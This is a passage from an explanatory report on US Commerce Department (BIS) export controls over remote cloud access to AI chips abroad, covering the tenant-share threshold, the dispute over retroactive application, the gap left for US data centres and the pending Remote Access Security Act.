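A tenant with 700 H100s gets the same computing power at the small site and the large one, but BIS's older control covers only the small one. The tenant's percentage is some evidence of why the operator bought the chips, because an operator probably bought most of a site's chips for a customer that uses 70 per cent of them, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the access is.

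The main objection is that BIS is applying a new interpretation to old sales. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that renting out computing capacity fell outside the EAR, and reaffirmed that advice in 2014. National Law Review describes an industry that grew in South-East Asia partly because renting out chips appeared lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

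Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in May 2026 makes the claim harder to defend, because it explained the 2023 requirement without mentioning remote users. Holland & Knight (2026) noted in June that BIS had not defined the "bona fide operators" who could keep using their chips. An operator who read the BIS guidance could reasonably have thought that having a Chinese customer was not a problem.

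BIS can reasonably argue that the 2009 advice was about whether the rental service needed a licence, whereas the 2023 rule was about exporting the chips. If a Malaysian operator ordered 1,000 H100s in 2024 solely because a Chinese company had agreed to rent them all, it is natural to say that the chips were for the Chinese company. But the word "for" does not imply a 50 per cent threshold. BIS stated that figure publicly in 2026, so a supplier could hardly have applied it in 2023.

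The dispute could affect even companies that don't plan to sell more chips. BIS tells companies that violated the older requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure, which can reduce a penalty but also gives BIS evidence of the violation. Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first. Whether a supplier violated the requirement will depend largely on what it knew about the operator's customers at the time of the sale, because the 2023 text made knowledge a condition.

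### Data centres in the United States and the Remote Access Security Act

Section 744.24 does not cover a Chinese company that rents accelerators in Texas. National Law Review explains that the control applies to exports, reexports and transfers inside a foreign country, and a chip in an American data centre has not been exported. The company could rent 10,000 H100s there, more than 13 times the threshold, without triggering this control, though other laws might still apply.

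This is a large gap if the aim is to limit what Chinese companies can train, because the chips' location doesn't affect the finished model. The gap is easier to justify if the aim is to keep the US government able to intervene, because American authorities can demand records from an operator in Texas and order it to cut off a customer far more easily than they can in Malaysia. The rule may also encourage Chinese customers to move their work from an American company's foreign sites to its domestic ones.

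BIS may have stopped at the border because of the limits of its legal authority. WilmerHale says BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control remote access to technologies such as AI chips through cloud services, apparently because BIS thought it needed a new law. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The bill had not become law when BIS issued the November rule, and it will lapse unless Congress enacts it by 3 January 2027.

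BIS therefore has to rely on its power over the hardware, by treating a new restricted customer as a change in the chips' end use. Critics can reply that only the subscriber has changed, since the chips still have the same owner, do the same kind of work and sit in the same building. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. A company might struggle to test this in court because judicial review of export control decisions is limited.

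If Congress passed the bill, BIS could control remote access directly and would no longer need to treat a new customer as a transfer of hardware. Because the bill concerns who uses the chips remotely, it could plausibly also cover data centres in the United States. Regulators would still have to decide how much access is too much, which chips to count and whether to add separate tenants together.
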